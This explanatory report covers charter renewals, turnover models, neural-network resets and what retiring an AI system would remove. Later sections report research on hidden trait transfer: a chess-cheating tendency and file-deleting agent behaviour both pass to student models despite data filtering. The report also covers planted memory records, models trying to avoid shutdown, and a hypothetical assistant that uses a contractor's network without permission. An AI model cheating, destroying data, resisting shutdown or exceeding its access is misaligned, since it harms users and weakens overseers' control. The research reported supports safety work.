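|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | 20 years | 3,000 tons of shipping space a year, reserved for private merchants | Its monopoly and its Indian territories |
| 1813 | 20 years | The monopoly of trade with India, except in tea | The tea and China trade, and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | 20 years | The China monopoly and all its commercial business | The government of India, and a dividend of 10.5 per cent paid from Indian revenues |
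| 1853 | None; until Parliament decided otherwise | The right to appoint Indian civil servants, who now sat a competitive examination, and a third of the seats on its board | The government of India |

Parliament held inquiries before renewing the East India Company's charter. A committee appointed in 1808 produced several long reports on the company's affairs before the 1813 act. The known expiry date also gave rivals time to organise, and merchants from ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow petitioned against the monopoly before it was due for renewal. The company could survive losing one privilege, so Parliament could end one and renew the others.

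The renewals mainly fixed problems that concerned people in Britain. Merchants who wanted to trade had members of Parliament to speak for them, but Indians who paid the company's taxes did not, and the 1833 settlement made them pay its shareholders' dividends too. Parliament also made large changes outside the renewal timetable, in 1773, after the company nearly went bankrupt, and again in 1784. Parliament ended the company's rule in 1858, the year after a great rebellion broke out in India. By then the charter had no end date, and Parliament removed the company for fault after four scheduled decisions had left it in power.

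The United States twice let a national bank's charter run out. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years. In 1811 the House shelved the renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank. If the charter had been permanent, the bank would have stayed open without a renewal bill.

The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 without a national bank to help it borrow, and in 1814 most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. Congress chartered a Second Bank in 1816, again for 20 years. Madison, who had argued in 1791 that the First Bank was unconstitutional, signed the new charter as president.

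The Second Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, asked for renewal in 1832, four years early, expecting that President Andrew Jackson would not dare to refuse in an election year. Both chambers agreed, but Jackson vetoed the bill, the Senate failed to override him, and he won re-election. Because the charter had an end date, Jackson needed only his veto and the support of just over a third of one chamber to stop the bank from continuing. Abolishing a permanent bank would have required majorities in both chambers, which he did not have in 1832.

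The federal charter ended in 1836, and the bank carried on under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841. Historians still disagree about how much its loss contributed to the financial panic of 1837. The two cases show that an expiring charter can end a powerful organisation against the wishes of a majority, but they don't show that ending it was wise.

### A broadcaster nobody expects to close

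The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, exists under a Royal Charter, which governments have renewed every ten or eleven years since the 1920s. The current charter expires in December 2027, and the UK government opened a public consultation on its replacement in December 2025. It then planned to publish detailed proposals in 2026 and bring a new charter to Parliament for debate. The new charter must take effect by 1 January 2028, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

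During the review, the government proposed making the BBC's charter permanent. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told a conference of editors that it was "bizarre" for the BBC to cease to exist if ministers missed a deadline. The BBC's terms, structure and funding would still be negotiated every few years (Screen Daily, 2026). The BBC had lobbied for the change, and its chairman, Samir Shah, called the existing system "really odd" (Eastern Eye, *Lisa Nandy ends BBC's fight for survival with permanent royal charter*, 2026).

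Making the BBC's charter permanent would not reduce public scrutiny much if nobody believes that a government would let the BBC close. An expiry date that nobody expects to be enforced does not test whether the BBC should exist, but it still makes managers anxious to please the ministers who draft the next charter. This is a particular problem because the BBC has to report on those ministers. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* objects that ministers would keep much of their influence through their powers over appointments and the licence fee that funds the BBC.

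### When renewal is a real decision

A renewal vote tests an incumbent only if the people voting could accept a refusal. The more disruption a lapse would cause, the worse the incumbent must be before they will refuse to renew it. Suppose an agency does $10 million more harm than good each year, or $120 million over another 12 years. If closing it suddenly would cause $200 million of disruption, a sensible legislature renews it. If another department could take over the useful work and cut the disruption to $20 million, the legislature closes it.

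A sunset clause therefore also depends on preparing the handover in advance. Texas could end its lottery commission because another department could run the lottery. If the grace period is too short, legislators may panic and renew the incumbent, but if it is long enough for the incumbent to obtain new authority, as the surveillance agencies did, the end date gets pushed back.

Legislators also have to vote on one incumbent at a time. Utah renews all its rules in a single bill, which hides the bad ones among the good. When a renewal is part of a defence bill, legislators are deciding whether to pass the whole bill rather than whether to keep the incumbent. Separate votes take time, so a state has to choose a few things to review well. Texas schedules about 22 agencies every two years for its staff of 30 to review, which is more feasible than reviewing every regulation each year.

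Someone other than the incumbent must gather the evidence, early enough for opponents to use it. Even a good review achieves little if the people harmed by a mistake have no say in the vote, like Indian taxpayers in 1833, or too little at stake to take part, like the customers of licensed barbers. Reviewers can partly make up for this by seeking evidence from those people, but the legislature still decides. Hawaii's auditor made the same recommendation three times without effect.

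## When replacement corrects errors: models and experiments

Replacement corrects nothing when the successor repeats the incumbent's errors, so testing candidates before they take over can help. A small model, invented for this report, illustrates how copying and testing interact.

### Copying and testing

Suppose a role passes through a series of incumbents, each either faulty or sound. At each replacement, the candidate copies the predecessor's trait with chance r. Otherwise the candidate is an independent draw, who is faulty with chance q = 0.3. The successor of a faulty incumbent is then faulty with chance

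a = r + (1 − r)q.

If candidates copy nothing (r = 0), the chance a that a fault survives one replacement is 0.3, and the chance that it survives three is 0.3³, or 0.027. If they copy nine times in ten (r = 0.9), a is 0.93 and the chance of surviving three is 0.93³, or about 0.80, so the fourth holder of the role would probably have the same fault as the first.

Copying also protects good traits. The successor of a sound incumbent is faulty with chance b = (1 − r)q, which is 0.3 without copying and 0.03 with heavy copying. Let f be the chance that the current incumbent is faulty and f′ the chance that the next one is. Then

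f′ = rf + (1 − r)q, so f′ − q = r(f − q).

Each replacement multiplies the fault rate's distance from q by r, so the long-run fault rate is 30 per cent for any r below 1. Turnover without testing only returns a role to the average candidate, which helps if the incumbent was worse than average and does harm if the incumbent was better.

Now suppose someone tests each candidate. The test rejects 80 per cent of faulty candidates and passes every sound one, and the selectors draw again until a candidate passes. The successor is then faulty with chance

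A = 0.2a / (0.2a + 1 − a) after a faulty incumbent, and

B = 0.2b / (0.2b + 1 − b) after a sound one.

In the long run, faults must end as often as they begin, so f(1 − A) = (1 − f)B. This gives f = B / (B + 1 − A).

| | No copying (r = 0) | Heavy copying (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No test: a fault survives three replacements | 2.7% | 80% |
| No test: long-run fault rate | 30% | 30% |
| Test: successor of a faulty incumbent is faulty (A) | 7.9% | 73% |
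| Test: successor of a sound incumbent is faulty (B) | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Test: average number of replacements until a fault ends | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Test: long-run fault rate | 7.9% | 2.2% |

With a test, copying delays the first correction but keeps later gains. If the first incumbent is faulty, heavy copying makes a faulty incumbent more likely for the first eight replacements and less likely from the ninth. With four-year terms, the ninth replacement comes after 36 years.

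The advantage of copying also depends on later tests being able to catch faults that earlier ones missed. Suppose the test always catches four of five equally common kinds of fault and never catches the fifth. A fault that passes once will then pass every time. The long-run rate is 7.9 per cent however much successors copy, and with heavy copying a fault of the fifth kind survives three replacements about 80 per cent of the time.

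The model omits the cost of a handover, the experience lost when the incumbent leaves and any drop in effort during a last term. It also replaces the whole incumbent at once, whereas most organisations replace a few people at a time and teach the newcomers how things are done.

### Newcomers and the organisation's shared beliefs

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation that teaches its members and learns from them in each period. In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. The organisation has 50 members and a "code", which represents its procedures and accepted beliefs. Each member, and the code, has a belief about every fact, recorded as 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts at 0 on every fact.

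1. *Members learn from the code.* Where the code has an opinion and a member disagrees, the member adopts the code's belief with chance p₁, the rate of socialisation.
2. *The code learns from members who know more than it does.* These are the members whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code's do. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes with chance 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. Here k is the number in this group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

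For example, suppose p₂ is 0.5 and five members hold more correct beliefs than the code contains. If four of them disagree with the code about a fact and one agrees, k is 3 and the code has an 87.5 per cent chance of changing.

If nobody leaves, all beliefs eventually converge, whether or not they are true, and learning stops. Fast socialisation makes this worse. Members who quickly adopt the code become better informed at first, but the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. The code ended up most accurate when it learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt its beliefs.

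March then gave each member a chance p₃ of being replaced in each period by a newcomer with random beliefs. He ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and measured the code's accuracy after 20 periods. Where socialisation was slow, more turnover made the code less accurate, because people left before they had learned much. Where socialisation was fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but a few were right about something the code had wrong. Turnover lowered the average member's knowledge in both cases.

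Turnover mattered more when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of reversing each period. A code that no longer learned would lose half its advantage over guessing in about 17 periods, since each period multiplies that advantage by 0.96. In the simulation without turnover, the code's accuracy rose and then fell to chance. With a turnover rate of 0.1, or about five of the 50 members per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. March compared only these two rates in the changing world, so the result does not show which turnover rate is best.

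The benefit of turnover depends on who the newcomers are. March noted that turnover would be much less useful if recruits' beliefs were closer to the code, which is the copying problem again. He also pointed out that when the world is changing, a member gains from staying in an organisation while others come and go. He therefore expected people to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others.

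*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organisations to the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helps and reduces the harm from fast socialisation. Both simulations are arguments about a mechanism and do not measure any real organisation. March's also assumes that the organisation can tell who is better informed, because the code learns only from members who really are. An organisation that listened to its most confident newcomers instead would benefit less from turnover, or not at all.

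### Discarding the oldest instead of the worst

Machine-learning researchers can replace an incumbent thousands of times under identical conditions, which nobody can do with presidents or judges. Their programs can also score every candidate, so these experiments resemble the model with a test. They provide little evidence about faults that don't show up in any score.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used a form of artificial evolution to design neural networks that recognise images. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths are its weights.) The search kept a population of 100 designs and repeated four steps:

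1. Pick 25 designs at random and choose the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent's design with one small random change.
3. Train the new design from scratch, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Discard the oldest design in the population.

The usual method picks some designs at random and discards the worst of them, so a good design can stay for the whole experiment. Under the ageing rule, every design leaves after 100 rounds, however good it is. A full search tested 20,000 designs, renewed the population about 200 times and took about seven days on 450 graphics processors.

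Real and colleagues compared the two rules in five smaller settings with different images and different ranges of possible designs. The ageing rule gave significantly more accurate designs in four of them. In the fifth, where the runs were extremely short, there was no significant difference. At full scale they compared only one ageing run with two runs of the usual method, so the result supports the same conclusion only weakly. In 2022 *Guided Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search With Efficient Performance Estimation* compared three rules on a standard benchmark, with five runs each. Discarding the oldest design gave the best results, discarding the worst design came second, and discarding the best design came last.

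Real and colleagues suggest that discarding good designs helps because training involves randomness, so a mediocre design sometimes gets a high score by luck. If 100 equally good designs each get one score with a typical error of one percentage point, the luckiest will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Under the usual rule, that design can keep its inflated score and produce many descendants. Under the ageing rule, a design lasts only if its descendants also score well after fresh training. In the terms of the copying model, ageing requires a new test with fresh mistakes.

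Real and colleagues checked this explanation on an artificial problem in which the only difficulty was noise in the scores. The ageing rule was never worse, and it was significantly better on the harder versions. They call the test a sanity check and leave fuller verification to later work.

Discarded designs could no longer be chosen as parents, but the program kept a record of every design and returned the most accurate one at the end. Removing designs by age therefore risked much less than limiting terms in an elected office, where voters cannot go back through all past presidents and reinstate the best.

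### New learners with old records

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Many store their experience in a "replay buffer" and train on it repeatedly. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents can learn too much from their earliest experiences and then fail to learn from later ones.

In one experiment, researchers let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 pieces of experience, then updated it 100,000 times on only those. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences. In another experiment, the same researchers took the records of an agent that was failing because it had trained too intensively on them, and gave them to a new agent with random weights, which improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The records were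 good enough to learn from, but the agent that had collected them could no longer use them.

Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset part or all of the agent's network on a schedule and kept the buffer. The table gives average scores on simulated movement tasks for Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, with a full reset every 200,000 steps. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

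| Updates per step of new experience | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 500 |
| 9 | 628 | 459 |
| 32 | 651 | 301 |
| 128 | 584 | 149 |
| 256 | 520 | 39 |

Resets helped most when the agent trained intensively on old experience. With one update per step, resets seem to have hurt performance, although the margins of error overlap. The best score with resets was well above the best score without them, so resets did more than make up for a bad setting.

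Performance also collapsed briefly after each reset, and when the researchers emptied the buffer too, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. On Atari video games, resetting only the last of five layers raised the score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human level, but resetting the whole network clearly hurt performance. Nikishin and colleagues think that the earlier layers had learned to interpret the screen, and that this knowledge was hard to replace.

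Later experiments have found both the benefit and the cost. *AltNet* (2025) alternates resets between networks to protect performance. When its experimenters stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, performance on a running task declined, even though it had seemed to level off. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) reports a median score of 375.5 with resets and 281.6 without, but with only six pairs of runs the difference could easily be chance. Dips after each reset reduced the lead. The experimenters had meant to reset the network only when too many of its units became inactive, but this was the case at every check, so a rule meant to remove networks for fault worked as a fixed schedule.

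### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn when its training data keep changing, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The tasks were equally hard on average. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task many did little better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and some did worse.

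In another test, the researchers added new kinds of image five at a time, up to 100. At first, a network that kept training did better than one that started from scratch at each stage, but it began to fall behind after about 40 kinds and was 5 per cent less accurate by the end.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few units at a time while the rest of the network keeps training. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer. Occasionally it gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network can already do. In the test with 100 kinds of image, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. A new unit contributes nothing at first and would be replaced next, so the algorithm protects it for a set number of updates. The network in that test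 did not lose plasticity.

The rule chooses which units to replace by their usefulness, and age only decides when a unit becomes eligible. It is therefore closer to removal for poor performance, with a probation period, than to planned turnover. A penalty on large weights, which revises the existing network without replacing any of it, also kept performance improving over at least 5,000 of the picture tasks. The penalty did not help against the primacy bias, where Soft Actor-Critic scored 412 with it and 501 without it. Whether revision can substitute for replacement seems to depend on the kind of fault.

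Other groups have since found problems with partial resets. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports that methods that reset individual units, including continual backpropagation, can make training unstable and even cause an agent's behaviour to collapse. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *FIRE* that a mild reset restores little ability to learn, while a strong one erases useful knowledge.

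Han and colleagues look for the smallest change that makes a network easy to train again. A layer's weight matrix W stretches some combinations of its inputs and shrinks others, and they link this unevenness to loss of plasticity. They replace W with W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), the closest matrix to W that stretches every combination equally. In tests on images, text and reinforcement learning, this consistently did better than both ordinary training and standard resets.

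The early experiments used small networks, so it was unclear whether language models lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per language at a time. After each cycle they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

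All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that it begins after T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. The researchers did not find an explanation for the decline.

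These results concern networks whose weights are still changing. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release, as Dohare and colleagues note, so answering questions does not make a released model worse at learning. To include a lot of new data, developers have usually discarded the old network and trained a new one on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

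### Generations that watch their predecessors

A learner can also inherit from its predecessor by watching it. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained agents in generations. Each new agent began with random weights and acted in the same environment as an agent from the previous generation that had finished learning. The new agent could see its predecessor often at first, then less and less until it had to act alone. It was rewarded only for its own performance, not for imitation, so it was free to ignore its predecessor.

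They compared the last generation with a single agent that had trained for as long as all the generations together. When learning a hidden sequence of digits, agents beat the single agent after one generation of accumulation. Agents also beat a single agent trained for as long as four generations at finding goals on a grid in the right order. In a route-planning task with 24 cities, two generations were enough to beat a single agent trained for as long as five, but later generations added little.

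Cook and colleagues attribute the single agent's weakness to the primacy bias, since it settled too early on a poor way of doing the task. Resetting its last two layers helped, and combining resets with generations gave higher scores than either did alone.

Some of the gain came from selection. Each generation contained several agents. In the grid task, newcomers saw only the best agent of the previous generation. In the digit task, they saw all of them and had to work out which to follow. They still improved, so the benefit does not depend entirely on an outside judge picking the right predecessor.

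The experiments also show how inheritance can go wrong. In another version, the weights stayed the same and each generation began with an empty memory. Cook and colleagues prepared these agents by training them beside a teacher that made deliberate mistakes. When the teacher was too accurate, agents relied on it too much and explored too little, so later generations improved less. When the teacher was too erratic, agents never learned to use a predecessor at all. The best teacher accuracy was higher in the grid task than in the digit task, probably because following another agent around a grid is harder to learn. Even there, agents did slightly worse in the last trial or two, when they mostly had no predecessor to follow.

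## What exactly would be retired in an AI system

When a judge retires, the court loses the judge's memory, habits and authority at once, because one person has them all. An AI system stores these separately, so its operators can replace one and keep the rest. An end date that applies to the wrong part may remove something that worked and leave the fault in place.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The model tends to believe anyone who writes like a lawyer. The agent's notes wrongly record that a kettle has a two-year guarantee. The shop also lets the agent pay out up to $500 without a human check, which is too much. Replacing the model's weights might make it less credulous, and erasing the notes would remove the false guarantee, but only changing the agent's permissions would lower the limit.

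### Seven things that could end

| What could be retired | What ends | What survives | Errors that go with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | One running copy and the conversation it is holding | The weights, the stored notes and all other copies | Misunderstandings in that conversation |
| The weights | The abilities and tendencies that training produced | Notes, permissions and any models trained on the old model's outputs | Faults of training that the successor does not share |
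| An agent's memory | Notes, summaries and saved routines | The weights and permissions | False or outdated entries, along with the true ones |
| A named character | A name, a manner and the instructions that create them | The weights, and usually the memory | Faults that the instructions caused, and trust that users misplaced in the name |
| A lineage | A series of models, each built or trained with the help of earlier ones | Models of separate origin, and text that the lineage has already published | Faults that pass from model to model |
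| A role or its permissions | Authority to act, such as passwords and spending limits | The system itself, which can do other work | Harm that depends on that access |
| An organisation run by AI | A legal body with its contracts, accounts and procedures | The AIs that ran it | Bad commitments, and faulty procedures that no single AI carries |

An AI agent's memory and permissions are hard to end completely. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found much more research on storing and finding this information than on revoking or repairing it. Deleting a record often only stops the agent from finding it, and a summary made from the record may survive. A saved password can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse. Erasing an agent's notes also won't cancel any commitments it has made, such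 as a half-completed purchase.

### Do AI agents age?

A released model's weights normally stay frozen, so an agent can decline only through what builds up around the weights or changes outside them. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured the decline caused by build-up with a benchmark called AgingBench, first posted in May 2026. They generated long series of conversations between a user and an assistant, such as a researcher's helper or a personal planner, and planted facts in them. Some facts later changed, and others resembled each other. At set points they asked the agent questions with fixed answers, so no judge had to rate the replies.

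The study tested ten memory systems and six models from the GPT and Claude families, in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. The main runs lasted 50 sessions, and the ranges below cover all ten memory systems with four of the models.

| Kind of decline | What goes wrong | Loss by session 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent drops details as it condenses its notes | 0 to 97 per cent of facts missing |
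| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one, which is still stored | Accuracy 3 to 59 percentage points lower than at session 8 |
| Revision | The agent gives the wrong version of a value that has changed | 4 to 87 per cent of changed values |
| Maintenance | Operators replace the model that maintains the memory, and stored facts disappear | From 21 points gained to 64 points lost, compared with no replacement |

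No memory system did best on all four. One that kept everything it was told lost no facts, but with GPT-4o mini it gave the wrong version of 87 per cent of changed values. Another, which repeatedly rewrote its notes to fit a word limit, gave the wrong version only 4 per cent of the time with the newer GPT-6 Luna, but lost 97 per cent of the facts that never changed.

The decline can also be hard to notice. When the agent searched a complete record of past conversations, its accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 37 points with both models. GPT-4o mini rarely answered that it did not know, and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone or something else. Accuracy was even lower when Zhu and colleagues asked for a task that depended on a fact, such as an email to "my gym", instead of asking for the fact directly.

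Agents can therefore age, but they do not have to, and the number of sessions an agent has run is a poor guide to its decline. When Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost 1 per cent of the facts over 50 sessions and did almost as well on the other three measures. GPT-4o mini lost 76 per cent with the same kind of memory. A limit of 50 sessions would retire both. Operators can also test an agent's memory without humiliating anyone, so one of the main arguments for giving judges a retirement age applies less strongly to AI systems. But the benchmark measures recall in scripted conversations and does not show whether an agent's goals or caution change over time.

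Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use the term *agent senescence* for a broader kind of decline. They picture an agent's behaviour as a point inside a region of acceptable operation, and call the agent senescent over any period in which the point never moves further from the region's edge. Read literally, this includes an agent that does not change and excludes a failing agent that briefly improves.

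They name four causes: shifts in the agent's behaviour, attackers who learn its limits, self-reinforcing biases, and settings that no longer suit the environment. Retiring the agent's memory would do little about the attackers, because they would still know the agent's limits.

Marín and Chaudhary claim that without adaptive controls, an agent will break some limit within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. They base this timescale on two sources by other researchers. One is a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42 per cent, with the decline typically starting around the 73rd interaction. The other is a set of eleven case studies of agents that failed in a live laboratory. Marín and Chaudhary leave their own quantitative testing to later work, so both their definition and the timescale are still proposals.

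### New weights with the old memory

If the shop replaces the refund agent's model but keeps the agent's notes, the new model will probably read that the kettle has a two-year guarantee and pay claims accordingly. Planted entries also survive the replacement. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can insert a false record during an ordinary conversation and that it may take effect long after the attacker has gone.

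The change can also destroy good information. In AgingBench's maintenance test, Zhu and colleagues had one model build a memory for 30 sessions, then had another model do all the later writing. They compared each run with an otherwise identical one in which the first model kept writing. The first model answered the questions in both, so any difference came from the change of writer.

The worst loss, 64 points, came in a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had built under a strict word limit. Memories that a model keeps rewriting mostly moved towards the level the new model reaches when it works alone, so a model that is stronger overall can lose more facts when it takes over. The change sometimes helped. Notes that GPT-4o mini had managed held 21 points more of their facts after another model took them over. Memories that store records and search them barely changed.

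An operator who wants to replace the weights without losing the agent's knowledge should therefore keep the original records as well as the summaries. The successor can then check an old summary against its source, which gives someone a chance to find the mistaken guarantee.

### Old weights with the memory wiped

Wiping the memory reverses the opposite set of errors. It removes the false guarantee and any decline caused by a crowded or badly condensed memory. But the model still accepts claims from people who write like lawyers. If a customer's confident letter caused the false entry, the next such letter may cause it again.

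The wipe also removes corrections. If an employee had added a note telling the agent to check legal threats with a manager, the agent would go back to paying the people who made them. A wipe on a fixed schedule suits an agent whose notes are mostly wrong or out of date, or whose weights are sound. If the notes correct faults in the model, each wipe makes the agent worse.

Operators can avoid some of this loss by restoring an earlier copy of the memory instead of emptying it. To do this, they need to know when the bad entry was added and which later entries depend on it. Ding and colleagues describe rollback as the rarest ability in the systems they surveyed.

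### A successor trained on its predecessor's outputs

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that do not appear in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl as its favourite animal after training.

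Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same internal layout can best imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, and so it picks up the love of owls too. In a different model, imitating the numbers does not produce that shift as reliably. The explanation also predicts which traits pass. Preferences for animals such as raccoons and frogs, which researchers could not evoke by shifting the model directly, did not pass through numbers either.

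Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that restricts changes to a few directions in the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found in November that the amount of data matters. With about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a student whose weights could all change did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student strongly preferred cats. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

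A teacher model can pass on behaviours and useful skills to its students, as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues adjusted a teacher so that it cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly, then trained students only on number sequences it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model without this training and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers that did not tend to cheat. A student's accuracy at counting letters also rose, from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that scored 95.2 per cent.

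The case closest to replacing a working agent comes from Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then collected 400 records of how it handled harmless tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion or a similar act and trained a student on the rest. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first choice was destructive 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the same model without this training.

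Part of that gap comes from the training format, which taught students to act at once. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions, its student still chose destruction first 6.9 per cent of the time. The rest of the gap remained when agents could investigate before acting: 33.9 per cent of the student's attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2 per cent for the student of the reversible teacher. Results on the ambiguous tasks ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across training runs. A student from a different model family inherited less, with a rise of 9.3 points over its own baseline.

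An AI auditor reread the retained records and found only one out of 1,200 to remove, and the student's behaviour did not improve. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait, though the filter itself may have left a trace by removing more records for some tasks than for others. They recommend testing how teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspecting the training data.

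If the shop trains its new refund model on the old one's best answers, the successor may therefore be credulous too, even if someone first removes every credulous answer. In the copying model described earlier, this raises the chance that a fault survives each replacement. The risk is greatest when the successor and the old model start from the same base model. Using a base model from another family lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. An end date for a whole lineage would also have to cover the text its models wrote, because a later model trained on that text could pick up the old traits.

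It may become possible to check a model's weights for such traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone. They also found that when an image generator used a student to interpret requests, a preference the student had learned from numbers changed the pictures. These traits were simple preferences, mostly for animals, and a tendency to trust the wrong people may be harder to detect.

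### The same weights under a new name

A company can end a character by changing its name, its manner and the instructions that define it. This removes faults that the old instructions caused. The model's other tendencies remain, but a new name can hide them.

Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During training, the student's system prompt called it ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student later named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers. It did so in 13 per cent with no system prompt and in 0.9 per cent when the prompt called it Qwen, although its weights were identical in all three cases. Anyone who tested the student only under the name Qwen would have concluded that the preference was gone, but it would have returned when the old name was restored.

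This is a small model with an artificial taste, and most tendencies are probably less sensitive to a name. But a rule that counted a new name as a new system would record a turnover when only the instructions had changed, so testers should test a renamed model under both its old and new names.

### Which AI is which

One set of weights can also behave like several agents. A LessWrong post, *different senses in which two ais can be the same*, gives the example of a model that is trained one way when it writes code and another way when it criticises code. If the model can tell the two situations apart, it may be useful to think of it as two agents. Because both agents use the same weights, retiring the critic would mean retraining the model or no longer using it to criticise code.

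In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show how difficult counting becomes outside a laboratory. They imagine a household that asks an assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Months later the police report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then those agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI made the decision, or even how many AIs took part.

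Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action of an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification lets a penalty reach the unit that did the harm. They give the example of twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what the other does. If the guilty twin does not care about her sister, punishing the sister will not change the guilty twin's behaviour.

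They give six reasons why thick identification is hard. An agent may run as a swarm of copies, and models from different companies may work as one team. Operators can replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing original remains. Instances may last minutes or years. A copy may include all, some or none of an agent's history. Finally, outsiders mostly see behaviour, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

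Piecemeal replacement is a particular problem for planned turnover because a term needs a starting date. If an agent may serve for two years, its operator could argue that a major update in the second year created a new agent with a full term. Some presidents have similarly argued that a new constitution restarted their count of terms.

Choosing the wrong unit can also defeat the purpose of keeping a retired system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, partly because models may try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving the weights reassures an agent only if those weights share its goals. If the goals depend on the agent's memory and current task, the weights alone do not preserve them.

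The proposed remedy is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to others. Owners would have to identify themselves publicly, which deals with thin identification.

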